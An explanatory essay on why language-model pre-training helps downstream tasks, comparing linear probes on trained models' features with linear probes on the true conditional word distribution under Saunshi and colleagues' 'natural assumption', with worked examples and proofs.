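# Linear Probes on Language-Model Features Versus Linear Probes on the True Conditional Distribution

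## What exactly is being compared?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Developers train one on large amounts of unlabelled writing, a stage called pre-training, and then use it for downstream tasks, which are classification tasks that played no part in pre-training, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) proposed an explanation for why learning to predict words helps with such tasks. It starts from the hypothesis that a linear rule on the true probabilities of words can solve them well. Later authors call this hypothesis the natural assumption. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared that rule with a linear rule on the internal vectors of trained models.

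### Predicting a missing word

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) uses the sentence "The early bird catches the worm" as an example. A next-word model processes it from left to right. Given "The early", it assigns each entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, without using any later words. A masked language model, such as BERT, receives the whole sentence with one or more words replaced by placeholders, and predicts the missing words from the remaining words on both sides. If "bird" is missing, the masked model can also use "catches the worm", while the next-word model has only "The early", which "train" or "morning" would continue about as well. If only the last word is missing, both models predict it from the same words, because nothing follows it.

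Saunshi and colleagues wrote about next-word models, while Liu and colleagues trained masked ones. The mathematics below is the same for both if s stands for the context, meaning either the preceding words or the text with its gap. Write p*(w | s) for the actual probability that the word w fills the position, given s, under whatever process generates the text. The list of these probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, is the true conditional distribution, p* for short. The model's own estimate is p(w | s), without the star. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the difference does not matter here.)

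The training text does not contain p*. For each context it contains only the single word that happened to stand there, and the training procedure computes a penalty of −log p(w | s) for that word: zero if the model gave it probability 1, and larger and larger as the probability shrinks towards 0. The average penalty over the words that p* would put in the gap is the cross-entropy:

H(p*, p) = − Σ p*(w | s) log p(w | s), summed over all words w.

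Suppose only two words can end the sentence about the bird, and writers choose "worm" 80% of the time and "bus" 20%. With natural logarithms, a model that predicts 50:50 has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that puts 99% on "worm" averages 0.93, because its penalty is so large when the word is "bus". Predicting 80:20 gives the lowest possible average, 0.50.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Adding and subtracting Σ p* log p* splits the cross-entropy in two:

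H(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p), where H(p*) = − Σ p* log p* and KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p* log(p* / p).

H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution. It measures the uncertainty in the text itself, which remains however good the model is. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the truth. To see that it is never negative, write minus the divergence as Σ p* log(p / p*). Since log x is at most x − 1, this sum is at most Σ (p − p*), which cannot exceed zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when p = p* for every word. In the example, the entropy is 0.50 and the 50:50 model adds a divergence of 0.19.

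The pre-training loss is the average of this quantity over all contexts, so it reaches its minimum exactly when the model's predictions equal p* in every context that occurs. Saunshi and colleagues start from this well-known fact because it identifies what a perfectly trained language model would have learned. Liu and colleagues say that a model at this minimum is in the saturation regime.

### Where the features sit

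A neural language model produces its probabilities in two stages. First the network, usually a transformer, converts the context into a vector of d numbers. These are the features, written f(s). Then a final step, the softmax output layer, turns the features into probabilities. The layer holds a vector φ(w), also of length d, for each word in the vocabulary. It takes the inner product of f(s) with each word vector, exponentiates the results so that they are all positive, and divides by their sum so that they add up to 1:

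p(w | s) = exp(f(s) · φ(w)) / Σ exp(f(s) · φ(w′)), with the sum running over all words w′.

In a toy case with two features and three words, f(s) is (2, 0) and the word vectors are (1, 0) for "worm", (0, 1) for "bus" and (−1, 0) for "the". Their inner products with f(s) are 2, 0 and −2. The exponentials of these are about 7.39, 1 and 0.14, which add up to about 8.52. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%.

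The softmax layer takes the features as input and outputs the probabilities. The training loss is computed only from those probabilities, and nobody specifies what the features should be. After pre-training, a user can discard the output layer and keep the network below it. Xiao and Zhu describe this as the usual way to apply a masked model to a new task.

The two vectors also differ in length. If the vocabulary has V words, p* has V entries while f(s) has d, and in ordinary language models d is much smaller than V. A softmax layer with such short word vectors cannot produce every possible distribution, so a model may be unable to match p* exactly even with unlimited training. Saunshi and colleagues prove that if the word vectors are fixed and a best such model exists, the average of the word vectors weighted by its predicted probabilities still equals the average weighted by the true ones.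 The artificial languages that Liu and colleagues used are small enough for large models to come very close to p* itself.

### Linear probes and fine-tuning

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on vectors from a model that is itself left unchanged. For a task with two classes, the probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the products (and possibly a constant), and chooses one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. With more classes, each class has its own set of weights, and the probe chooses the class with the highest total. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method under that name to study networks layer by layer, and reported that classes are easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

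*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes two limits of probes, a standard tool in the field. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe found, and an unsuccessful one does not show that the information is missing, since the probe may be too simple to extract it. The first limit matters little here, because the comparison concerns what a linear rule can extract from a vector, not what the network does with it. The second matters a great deal, because a vector may contain information that a linear rule cannot extract.

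Fine-tuning, the main alternative to probing, also places a new classifier on top of the network, but it adjusts the network's parameters along with the classifier's, so the features change to suit the task. Liu and colleagues report results for both methods, but only probing suits this comparison, because a probe's accuracy depends on the features as pre-training left them. Fine-tuning also can't be applied to p*, which is a fixed list of probabilities with no adjustable network behind it.

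The comparison can now be stated exactly. Let g be any procedure that turns a text s into a vector, and let y be the correct label, +1 or −1. Saunshi and colleagues measure how well g serves a task by the lowest average loss that any choice of weights v can achieve on it:

L(g) = the minimum over v of the average of ℓ(v · g(s), y),

where ℓ is a standard classification penalty such as the logistic loss. One side of the comparison is L(f), the result for a linear classifier on a trained model's features. The other is L(p*), the result for a linear classifier on the true conditional distribution, which gives each vocabulary word a weight and adds up the words' probabilities multiplied by their weights. Experiments approximate these minima by fitting the weights to labelled examples, and usually report accuracy in place of loss. In a masked model there is a feature vector and a conditional distribution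 at every position of the text, and Liu and colleagues joined them end to end, so that each classifier had the whole sentence to work with.

### Two vectors from one text

Such a comparison mostly does not measure which vector contains more information about the label, because f and p* are both functions of the same text. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, no computation on a piece of data can increase the information it carries about something else. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied this result to BERT. BERT's features cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does, and they contain exactly as much if different sentences always receive different features, which is a mild condition.

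The same ceiling holds for p*, though p* may fall below it, because two texts that differ in other ways have the same conditional distribution if they make the same words equally likely in the gap. The model's features and p* may therefore carry different information. Even when they carry the same information, linear classifiers on the two vectors can perform very differently.

For example, in the language where only "worm" and "bus" can fill the gap, let q be the probability of "worm", and suppose the label is "uncertain" when q is between 40% and 60% and "certain" otherwise. The distribution p* always determines the label. But a linear rule on p* fails, because with two words it amounts to a single cut-off on q, and the uncertain cases lie in the middle with certain ones on either side. If a vector contains q(1 − q), a linear rule on that vector can give the right answer every time, using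 a cut-off at 0.24. It succeeds because the non-linear calculation it could not perform has already been done, even though q(1 − q) adds no information beyond p*.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) turned this observation into a definition and illustrated it with an encrypted message. The message carries full information about the plans it describes but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it, and decryption creates information that this reader can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) gives the formula. A vector's usable information for a family of permitted predictors is the lowest cross-entropy any of them can reach in predicting the label without the vector, minus the lowest they can reach with it. This equals ordinary mutual information when the family contains every possible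 predictor. If the family contains only linear predictors, a vector that encodes the label in a highly non-linear form can have close to zero usable information.

Pimentel and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the data-processing inequality. They argue that if the aim of probing is to estimate how much information a vector holds, researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, and that preferring simple probes is a mistake. This is right given that aim, but it would leave little to compare here, because a powerful enough probe could in principle reconstruct the text from the features and work out the label from that. They also grant, however, that features may make information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. L(f) and L(p*) differ because of how easily a linear rule can extract the information, so the restriction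 to linear classifiers is part of the question here.

### Why the test needs artificial text

Anyone can compute f by running a model, but p* is not known for any natural language. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls this true distribution "unknown and complex". Counting continuations in a corpus does not recover it, because a context of twenty words will seldom occur twice even in a very large corpus, and one occurrence shows only one continuation, not the probability of each possible one. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) notes that researchers therefore cannot directly measure, on natural text, how close a model is to the distribution it estimates.

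Researchers can compute the true conditional distribution if they generate the text by a process with known probabilities. *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (2022) uses an artificial grammar whose rules have fixed probabilities, so a masked model's predictions can be checked against the true ones. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) computes exact next-word probabilities for a tree-structured language without training any model. Liu and colleagues compute p* for a masked position from the probabilities of complete sentences. They put each vocabulary word into the gap in turn, compute the probability of the resulting sentence, and divide it by the total over all the words.

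Here is the calculation for a language of two-word sentences. The generating process first picks a topic, farm or sea, with equal chances. On the farm, each word is "hen" with probability 0.8 and "boat" with probability 0.2. At sea, the probabilities are reversed. Suppose the first word is missing and the second is "boat". Averaged over the two topics, "hen boat" has probability 0.16 and "boat boat" has probability 0.34. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives p* = 32% for "hen" and 68% for "boat". The topic never appears in the text. Recovering hidden quantities of this sort is the downstream task in two of the three artificial datasets that Liu and colleagues built. Their other source of text was OPT, an existing language model. Sentences sampled from OPT follow its probabilities, so for those sentences the model's probabilities are the true ones.

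Settings where the true probabilities are known differ from ordinary language and ordinary training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) note in the conference version of their paper that models trained on real large-scale corpora typically do not reach the saturation regime, because training time and model size are limited.

The question is whether a linear classifier does better on the features of a trained language model or on p*, the true conditional distribution that the model was trained to predict. On artificial text, Liu and colleagues found that the linear probe on the features of a normally trained model was clearly more accurate than the linear probe on p*. One might have expected p* to do at least as well, since it is the target of all of pre-training and a model's own predictions can only approach it.

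## What does the natural assumption say, and why believe it?

Saunshi and colleagues arrive at the assumption through the sentence-completion reformulation, which turns a question about a whole text into a question about the word that follows it. For example, a writer who has just finished a favourable film review is more likely to add ":)" than ":(", and the opposite holds after a hostile review. Anyone who knew the true probabilities of the next word could therefore classify the review by comparing the probabilities of ":)" and ":(".

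Most reviews do not end in an emoticon, so both probabilities may be very small. A prompt, meaning a few words appended to the text, can raise the probability of words that distinguish the two kinds of review well. For example, the next word after "This movie is" will often be an adjective, such as "brilliant" or "dull". The prompt becomes part of the context s, so the classifier uses p* conditioned on both the review and the prompt.

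### A linear rule on the true probabilities

Comparing two probabilities is a linear operation. Give ":)" a weight of +1, ":(" a weight of −1 and every other word in the vocabulary a weight of 0, and write v for the whole list of weights. Then

v · p*(s) = Σ v(w) p*(w | s) = p*(":)" | s) − p*(":(" | s).

If ":)" has a probability of 3% and ":(" a probability of 1%, the score is 0.02, and its positive sign means "favourable".

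A linear classifier can combine weak evidence from hundreds of words instead of comparing only two. With the prompt in place, it can give "brilliant" a large positive weight, "good" a smaller one and "dull" a negative one. These weights come from fitting labelled examples, so nobody has to choose the words in advance. This makes the assumption easier to believe than the emoticon example alone would suggest, because it requires only that some weighting of the vocabulary works, even if a person would not think of it.

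Definition 3.1 of Saunshi and colleagues makes this precise. A task is (τ, B)-natural if

the minimum, over all v with |v(w)| ≤ B for every word w, of the average of ℓ(v · p*(s), y) is at most τ.

The number τ is a ceiling on the loss of the best permitted classifier, and B caps the size of its largest weight. Without that cap, the minimum loss would be L(p*). The formula needs no separate constant term. The probabilities add up to 1, so adding 0.5 to every weight adds 0.5 to every score.

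Tasks can be more or less natural in this sense. A classifier whose weights are all zero has a logistic loss of log 2, about 0.69, on every text, so every two-class task is (log 2, B)-natural for any B. Raising B allows more classifiers, so it never raises the lowest achievable loss. The definition is therefore informative about a task only when τ is small and B is moderate. Later authors use "the natural assumption" less formally to mean that the tasks people care about meet the definition with such values.

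### What τ and B depend on

In an appendix, Saunshi and colleagues relate τ and B to more familiar quantities. For tasks that fit the sentence-completion pattern, τ is at most four times the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach given how ambiguous the labels are. B is one divided by the probability mass of the telling words.

A simple case shows where these figures come from. Suppose that the telling words have a total probability of α after every text, and that the favourable ones make up a share η of that total. Suppose also that η is the chance that a reader would label the text favourable. Give the favourable words a weight of 1/α, the unfavourable ones −1/α and all others 0. The score is then η − (1 − η) = 2η − 1. The hinge loss, a common penalty, is 1 minus the score for a favourable text and 1 plus the score for an unfavourable one, as long as the score lies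 between −1 and 1. Its average for this text is

η(2 − 2η) + (1 − η)(2η) = 4η(1 − η).

This is at most four times the Bayes error at that text, which is the smaller of η and 1 − η.

For example, suppose ":)" and ":(" split their probability 90:10 after half the reviews, 90% of which are favourable, and 10:90 after the other half, 10% of which are favourable. No other word's probability depends on the kind of review. If the two emoticons have a total probability of only 0.1%, weights of +1 and −1 produce scores of ±0.0008. The average hinge loss is then 0.9994, barely below the loss of 1 from all-zero weights. Weights of ±1,000 produce scores of ±0.8 and reduce the loss to 0.36, which no smaller weights can do. If a prompt raises the emoticons' total probability to 20% with the same splits, weights of ±5 give the same loss. The prompt therefore leaves τ unchanged and cuts B by a factor of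 200.

With exact probabilities, all three classifiers have the same accuracy, 90%, because only the sign of the score decides the class. But a model's probabilities are always slightly wrong, and large weights magnify the errors. If a model overestimates the probability of ":(" by 0.0009, a weight of −1,000 lowers the score by 0.9, enough to turn 0.8 into −0.1 and reverse the decision. With a weight of −5, the same error lowers the score by 0.0045. In general, if the errors in a model's probabilities add up to ε for some text, the score changes by at most Bε, which is why the error bounds that Saunshi and colleagues prove depend on B.

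The link between τ and the Bayes error depends on the word probabilities tracking the labels. For example, deciding whether a review has an even number of words has a Bayes error of zero, because counting the words gives the answer. But the next word gives almost no clue to whether the count is even, so the task is far from natural.

A more recent theory, from *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026), keeps this condition separate. It covers both next-word and masked prediction, and defines the evidence for a class as a weighted sum of true word probabilities. A word has zero weight for a class unless the class occurs more often than some threshold when that word fills the position. Above the threshold, the weight grows with that frequency. In "traveled to Jordan", for example, many other place names could replace "Jordan", and their probabilities add up to evidence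 that the position holds a location. Wang assumes that the total evidence never falls below a fixed minimum, which serves much the same purpose as a lower limit on the mass of telling words. The error bound then includes a separate term for how badly this evidence fits the labels. The theory doesn't guarantee that this term is small, so one must still assume, for each task, that word probabilities match the classes people care about.

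### A stricter version for low-dimensional models

Definition 3.1 allows any list of weights, with one entry for each of the tens of thousands of words in an ordinary vocabulary. Even the best softmax model with d features may be unable to support all of them, because it is sure to match p* only in the probability-weighted average of the word vectors. This is Proposition 2.2 of Saunshi and colleagues:

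Σ φ(w) p(w | s) = Σ φ(w) p*(w | s).

If each word's weight is v(w) = λ · φ(w) for some vector λ of length d, then taking the dot product of both sides of the equation with λ gives Σ v(w) p(w | s) = Σ v(w) p*(w | s). A classifier with these weights therefore produces the same score from the model's predictions as from the true probabilities. This is not guaranteed for weights of any other form.

Suppose a model has one feature and three words, with word vectors of 1 for "good", 1 for "fine" and −1 for "bad". Because "good" and "fine" have the same vector, the model always gives them equal probabilities. In one context the true probabilities p* are 50%, 10% and 40%, and in another they are 10%, 50% and 40%. The best model predicts 30%, 30% and 40% in both contexts. The weights (1, 1, −1), which correspond to λ = 1, give a score of 0.2 in both contexts, whether applied to the model's predictions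 or to p*. The weights (1, −1, 0) separate the contexts when applied to p*, with scores of +0.4 and −0.4, but give zero in both when applied to the model's predictions.

Definition 3.2 therefore restricts the classifier to weights of the form λ · φ(w), the span of the word vectors. It calls a task natural with respect to those vectors if such a classifier reaches a loss of τ within the cap B. Any task that meets this definition also meets Definition 3.1 with the same τ and B.

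The converse depends on how the word vectors are arranged. If some permitted list of weights differs from the best unrestricted list by at most δ at every word, then no score changes by more than δ, because the probabilities add up to 1. The logistic and hinge losses change no faster than the score, so the restriction increases τ and B by at most δ each. The restricted version therefore requires that words which should have similar weights have similar vectors.

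There is some reason to expect this. Wang proves, under regularity conditions, that when a softmax model predicts accurately, the distance between two words' vectors tracks how much their contexts differ. In a simulated language of 48 words in 16 groups of synonyms, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79 across pairs of groups. But the guarantee is weaker for rare words, and a classifier may need to separate words that have similar contexts. For example, "good" and "bad" fit into many of the same sentences, but a sentiment task needs their weights to have opposite signs. Their vectors will differ clearly only to the extent that the rest of the text usually indicates which of the two is coming.

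### From the next word to a masked word

Saunshi and colleagues stated the assumption for next-word models and left BERT and similar models to future work, but Definition 3.1 applies unchanged if s is a text with a gap. The prompt can then contain the gap. For example, a review can be followed by "It was ___", with "great" and "terrible" as the telling words.

Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, restate the assumption in this masked form, as a linear classifier on exact masked-word probabilities, and prove that it holds for certain kinds of artificial text. Liu and colleagues, who named the assumption, also apply it to masked models, but they use no prompt and join the distributions from every position in the sentence. The distribution at each position does not depend on the word there, because the mask hides it. If "dreadful" is the only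 hostile word in a review, only the distributions at the other positions can reflect it.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) uses "natural task" in a different sense. It considers masked models of increasing width and calls a task natural if the derivative of the task's loss with respect to the model's output goes to zero on every example as the width goes to infinity. In effect, a wide enough pre-trained model must fill the gap in the prompt correctly before any training on the task. This condition applies to trained networks and a particular prompt, whereas Definition 3.1 applies to p* and lets a classifier fit its weights to the task. Malladi and colleagues note that only tasks with a well-suited prompt can be natural in their sense.

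Their experiments give the sentence-completion argument some indirect support. On 14 language tasks, they tested a kernel method that approximates fine-tuning by treating the network as linear in its parameters near their pre-trained values. The method performed well only when a meaningful prompt turned the task into filling in a blank, which suggests that many ordinary tasks resemble word prediction when worded suitably. But the experiments tested how trained networks behave during fine-tuning and did not directly test linear rules on p*.

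### Tasks for which it is implausible

Nobody can check Definition 3.1 directly for natural language, because p* is unknown. The closest substitute for p* is a strong model's estimate, such as the GPT-2 probabilities that Saunshi and colleagues used in their tests. It is easier to say where the assumption is likely to fail.

One kind of failure occurs when p* leaves out what the label depends on. For example, the language of "hen" and "boat" could have a third topic, the harbour, where 50% of the words are "hen", compared with 80% on the farm and 20% at sea. If the rest of a text shows for certain that the topic is the harbour, the missing word is "hen" with probability 50%. The probability is also 50% if the rest of the text rules out the harbour and leaves farm and sea equally likely. No rule on that distribution, linear or otherwise, can therefore tell whether the topic is the harbour.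 Wei and colleagues meet the same difficulty. Their proof for a linear classifier without a trained prompt requires at least as many words in the vocabulary as there are hidden states generating the text, but they expect realistic language to have more hidden states than words. They prove that training a prompt together with the classifier can relax this requirement if the label depends on few enough of those states.

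The choice of position also matters because some positions, such as those an article fills, carry little meaning, as Wei and colleagues point out. In "I saw ___ film on Friday", the gap will probably contain "the" or "a" whether the writer loved the film or hated it, so the distribution there is nearly useless for predicting sentiment. A prompt moves the prediction to a more informative position, and joining all the positions, as Liu and colleagues do, reduces the effect of one uninformative gap. Neither remedy helps with a label that word probabilities don't reflect at any position, such as whether the number of words is even.

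Sometimes p* contains the information but a linear rule cannot extract it, as with the labels "certain" and "uncertain" in the language of "worm" and "bus". Raising B does not help, because it allows larger weights but the rule is still linear.

Tasks that depend on very rare words are doubtful for another reason. In *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations*, Wu, Lee and Ge define tasks through logits, the inner products of features and word vectors before the softmax exponentiates them, whereas Saunshi and colleagues use probabilities. Wu and colleagues assume that a task depends on a small set of words, as sentiment depends mostly on words similar to "positive" and "negative". But they show that a simple linear rule on logits can be sensitive to differences among words that almost never occur. They call this unnatural, because whether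 a word has probability 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰ should not affect a text's label. The logits for these two probabilities differ by about 11.5 if the normalising sum is the same, but the probabilities differ by about 0.00001, so a linear rule on p* would need a weight of about 100,000 to move its score by 1. The cap B therefore excludes rules that Wu and colleagues have to exclude by adding a threshold to their definition.

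### Two claims that are easy to mistake for it

The natural assumption is that some linear rule on p* does well at the task in question. This does not imply that p* is the best possible set of features, because Definition 3.1 does not compare p* with other features. For example, a task could be (0.3, 10)-natural even if a linear classifier on some trained model's features reaches a loss of 0.1. Nor is p* optimal among all vectors, since a vector with the correct label as one of its entries would beat it on any task that p* does not already solve perfectly.

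To refute the assumption for a task, one would have to show that every linear rule on p* with reasonable weights does badly in absolute terms. Finding another vector that does better is enough to refute the optimality of p*. Liu and colleagues found such a vector, since a linear probe on their trained features was more accurate than one on p*. How far this result also counts against the assumption depends on how well the probe on p* did by itself.

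The other claim is that a good fit to p* is a main reason language models do well on new tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this view to earlier theoretical work, including that of Saunshi and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues. The assumption supplies part of such an explanation. If a linear rule on p* solves a task and a model's predictions are close to p*, then the same rule applied to those predictions will nearly solve the task, provided its weights are not too large. But a trained network could fit p* closely and still get most of its accuracy on a natural task from something else, such as features from which a linear rule can extract the relevant information more easily than from p*.

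Researchers can test this explanation by holding the predictions fixed, or nearly so, and checking whether accuracy on the task changes. Liu and colleagues found that it does, and concluded that the natural assumption cannot fully explain how well language models perform. Their conclusion concerns the explanation and doesn't affect whether a task satisfies Definition 3.1, because the definition refers only to the text, the labels and p*, not to any trained network.

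## What does the framework guarantee, and does it rule out better features?

No trained model outputs p* exactly, so the natural assumption alone does not guarantee that a real model will do well on any task. Saunshi and colleagues prove that if a model's pre-training loss is close enough to the minimum, a linear classifier on its predicted probabilities does almost as well on a natural task as the best permitted classifier on p*. A second theorem covers a shorter vector computed from those probabilities, and a lemma extends the result to the features f under an extra assumption.

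### From a good fit to a low classification loss

Let ε now stand for a model's excess pre-training loss, which is its loss minus the lowest possible loss. This equals the KL divergence between p* and the model's predictions p, averaged over the pre-training contexts. According to Theorem 4.1, if a task is (τ, B)-natural, then

L(p) ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

γ measures how well the pre-training text covers the texts of the task. It is the largest number, up to 1, for which every text is at least γ times as probable in pre-training as in the task. For example, if film reviews make up a tenth of the pre-training text and the task draws on the same reviews in the same proportions, γ is 0.1. If the task includes a text that could never occur in pre-training, no positive γ qualifies and the theorem does not apply.

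The proof takes the weights v that achieve a loss of τ on p*, none of them larger than B, and applies them unchanged to the model's predictions. Fitting new weights cannot raise the loss, so an upper bound on the loss with v is also an upper bound on L(p).

The first step concerns the task's own texts. Replacing p* with p changes the score of a text by v · (p − p*), and the logistic and hinge losses change no faster than the score. The average loss therefore rises by at most the average absolute error in the score. By Jensen's inequality, an average of absolute values is at most the square root of the average of their squares, so

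L(p) ≤ τ + √(average of (v · (p − p*))² over the task's texts).

The next step bounds the task error using the pre-training error, because ε limits the errors only in pre-training. Each text's probability in pre-training is at least γ times its probability in the task, and squared errors are never negative, so the average squared error on the task is at most 1/γ times the average in pre-training. This bound covers the worst case, in which the model makes all its errors on the task's texts. If those texts are a thousandth of the pre-training distribution, the excess loss on them could be 1,000ε.

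The last step connects errors in the score to the pre-training loss. Since no weight exceeds B, the error in a score is at most B times Σ|p − p*|, the total error in the probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that total to √(2 KL(p* ‖ p)). For example, in the language of "worm" and "bus", a model that predicts 50:50 when the truth is 80:20 has a total error of 0.6. The KL divergence is 0.19, so Pinsker's limit is 0.62. Together, the two bounds limit the squared error in the score to 2B² times the KL divergence, and this limit averages 2B²ε over the pre-training contexts. Dividing by γ and taking the square root gives the added term in the theorem.

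### How small the excess loss has to be

With B = 5 and γ = 0.1, an excess loss of 0.001 adds about 0.71 to τ. The guarantee is then uninformative even if τ is zero, because a classifier whose weights are all zero already has a logistic loss of 0.69. An excess loss of 0.00001 adds about 0.07, which is informative. The added term is proportional to the square root of the excess loss, so the excess loss must fall a hundredfold to make the term ten times smaller.

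The size of the weights, B, matters even more. The emoticon classifier needed a B of 5 with a prompt and 1,000 without one. To keep the added term at 0.1 with γ = 0.1, a model's excess loss can be at most 0.00002 in the first case and 0.0000000005 in the second, so by this calculation the prompt allows 40,000 times as much excess loss. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this could explain why prompts improve accuracy. However, a prompt may also reduce γ, since a review followed by "This movie is" is presumably rarer in the pre-training text than the review alone.

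Real models rarely get this close to the minimum loss, even on artificial text. On one of Liu and colleagues' artificial languages, a normally trained transformer reached a pre-training loss of 3.204, compared with a minimum of 3.196. With B = 5 and perfect coverage (γ = 1), that excess of 0.008 still adds 0.63 to the bound.

The bound is loose partly because it treats coverage as a worst case. A sharper version, Theorem 5.1, replaces γ with a coefficient that depends on where the model makes its errors. If the errors follow the same pattern on the task's texts as elsewhere, this coefficient is close to 1 however rare those texts are. An excess loss of 0.001 then adds 0.22 instead of 0.71. But computing the coefficient requires p*, so nobody can check it for natural language.

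Bounds based on cross-entropy have a similar weakness in other settings. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies how pre-training prepares a model for later training, and finds that bounds derived from the cross-entropy of whole sequences can become vacuous as the sequences get longer. It proposes tracking coverage instead, roughly whether the model assigns enough probability to good responses.

Theorem 4.1 is therefore useful mainly for identifying four quantities that suffice for good performance when they are favourable, and for showing how they trade off. It does not predict the accuracy of any particular model.

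### Conditional mean features

For ordinary language models, part of the added term in Theorem 4.1 remains however long training lasts. A softmax layer with short word vectors cannot match p* in every context, so ε never reaches zero. Saunshi and colleagues remove that part of the term by using a different vector and a narrower class of tasks.

The vector is the average of the word vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities:

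Φp(s) = Σ φ(w) p(w | s).

They call its entries conditional mean features. In the earlier toy case, the word vectors were (1, 0) for "worm", (0, 1) for "bus" and (−1, 0) for "the", and the model gave these words probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%, so the conditional mean features are about (0.85, 0.12). There are as many of these features as there are entries in f, which was (2, 0), and anyone can compute them from a trained model.

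A linear classifier on Φp with weights λ gives the same score as a classifier on p that assigns each word the weight λ · φ(w). These are the weights that Definition 3.2 allows. Theorem 4.2 accordingly applies to tasks that are natural with respect to the word vectors, and for those tasks

L(Φp) ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

The formula is unchanged, but ε is now the excess over the best model with the same word vectors, so it can reach zero even if no such model can match p*.

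The proof differs only in its last step, where Pinsker's inequality is too weak because its bound includes all of the distance from p*, even the part that no softmax model could remove. The new step treats the loss in one context as a function of the feature vector. The slope of this function in the direction λ is λ · Φp − λ · Φp*, which is the error in the classifier's score. Its curvature in that direction is the variance of λ · φ(w) under the model's predictions, which is at most B² because no weight exceeds B. If the slope is g, a step of the right length therefore lowers the loss by at least g²/(2B²). The loss cannot fall by more than its excess over the minimum, so g² is at most 2B² times that excess.

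Saunshi and colleagues also looked for the square-root relationship in experiments. They trained models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on film and product reviews. At each checkpoint, they compared the validation loss with the logistic loss of a sentiment classifier on Φp. A square-root curve with three fitted constants fit the points to some extent. This is weak support, because an upper bound does not determine the shape of the curve beneath it. Later checkpoints also had both more training and lower loss, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

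### From conditional means to the features

Researchers usually probe f, not Φp, and neither theorem covers f. Lemma 4.3 connects the two vectors through the log partition function, log Z. Here Z is the sum by which the softmax layer divides, viewed as a function of the feature vector θ. Suppose that for some symmetric matrix A, vector b and constant c,

log Z(θ) = ½ θ · Aθ + b · θ + c.

The gradient of the left side is the probability-weighted average of the word vectors, which is Φp. The gradient of the right side is Aθ + b. Setting θ = f(s) gives

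Φp(s) = A f(s) + b.

Any linear classifier on Φp is then also a linear classifier on f, as long as classifiers may include a constant term. Therefore L(f) ≤ L(Φp), so the guarantee of Theorem 4.2 extends to the features.

The quadratic form would be a good approximation if the word vectors were distributed like draws from a Gaussian, because weighting a Gaussian by exp(θ · φ) shifts its mean in proportion to θ without changing its shape. But the form cannot hold for every θ in a real model with a finite vocabulary, because an average of the word vectors stays within a bounded region, while Aθ + b grows without limit as θ does. The supporting result that Saunshi and colleagues prove for Gaussian word vectors therefore requires the inner products of θ with those vectors to have bounded variance.

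They tested the assumption on the smallest version of GPT-2, a next-word model with 117 million parameters. They fitted A and b to 20,000 feature vectors from three datasets: SST (sentences from film reviews), IMDb (whole film reviews) and AG News (news articles). The resulting quadratic function matched log Z closely, but the linear relation between f and Φp was much less exact. The squared error of the linear fit, as a fraction of the average squared length of Φp, was 0.28 on SST, 0.39 on AG News and 0.18 on IMDb, where 0 would be a perfect fit. Both findings can be true because two functions can have nearly equal values but different slopes, and the lemma depends on the slopes.

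The share of the variation between texts that the linear fit misses is at least as large as these fractions, and may be larger. This is because the squared length of Φp includes the part that is the same for every text, which the constant b can reproduce without using f.

The lemma's assumption, which extends the guarantee to f, would also nearly always rule out better features if it held exactly. If A has an inverse, then f = A⁻¹(Φp − b), so every linear classifier on f is also a linear classifier on Φp, and the two vectors have the same best loss. In the saturation regime, where p equals p*, f would then be a linear function of p* plus a constant, so no linear classifier on f could reach a lower loss than the best one on p*. The matrix A has an inverse unless f can move in some direction without changing any prediction. The residuals in GPT-2 show that the assumption does not hold exactly.

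Wang proves a guarantee for linear probes on f without assuming that log Z is quadratic. The proof assumes instead that words indicating the same class occur in similar contexts, which gives them similar vectors when the model predicts well. A linear probe on f can then tell the classes apart, because the logarithm of the total evidence for each class is close to linear in f, up to a term that all the classes share. The theorem bounds how much more often the probe errs than the best possible classifier. The bound shrinks with more labelled examples, smaller prediction error and more tightly grouped word vectors, but exact predictions alone do not bring it to zero.

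### What GPT-2's features and probabilities achieved

Saunshi and colleagues compared several vectors from the same GPT-2 model. For each text they took f at the last token, which has 768 entries, and fitted a logistic regression without changing the model. They did the same with four vectors computed from the predicted probabilities of the next word:

- the conditional mean features Φp;
- the probabilities of 14 hand-picked words, such as ":)", "charming" and "boring" for SST, counted with and without a preceding space (at most 30 entries);
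- the probabilities of only one or two tokens per class, such as ":)" and ":(";
- a random projection of all the probabilities to 768 entries.

SST has two classes, with 6,920 training sentences and 1,821 test sentences. AG News has four topics and 7,600 test articles. The prompts were "This movie is" for SST and "This article is about" for AG News. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes fine-tuning for reference.

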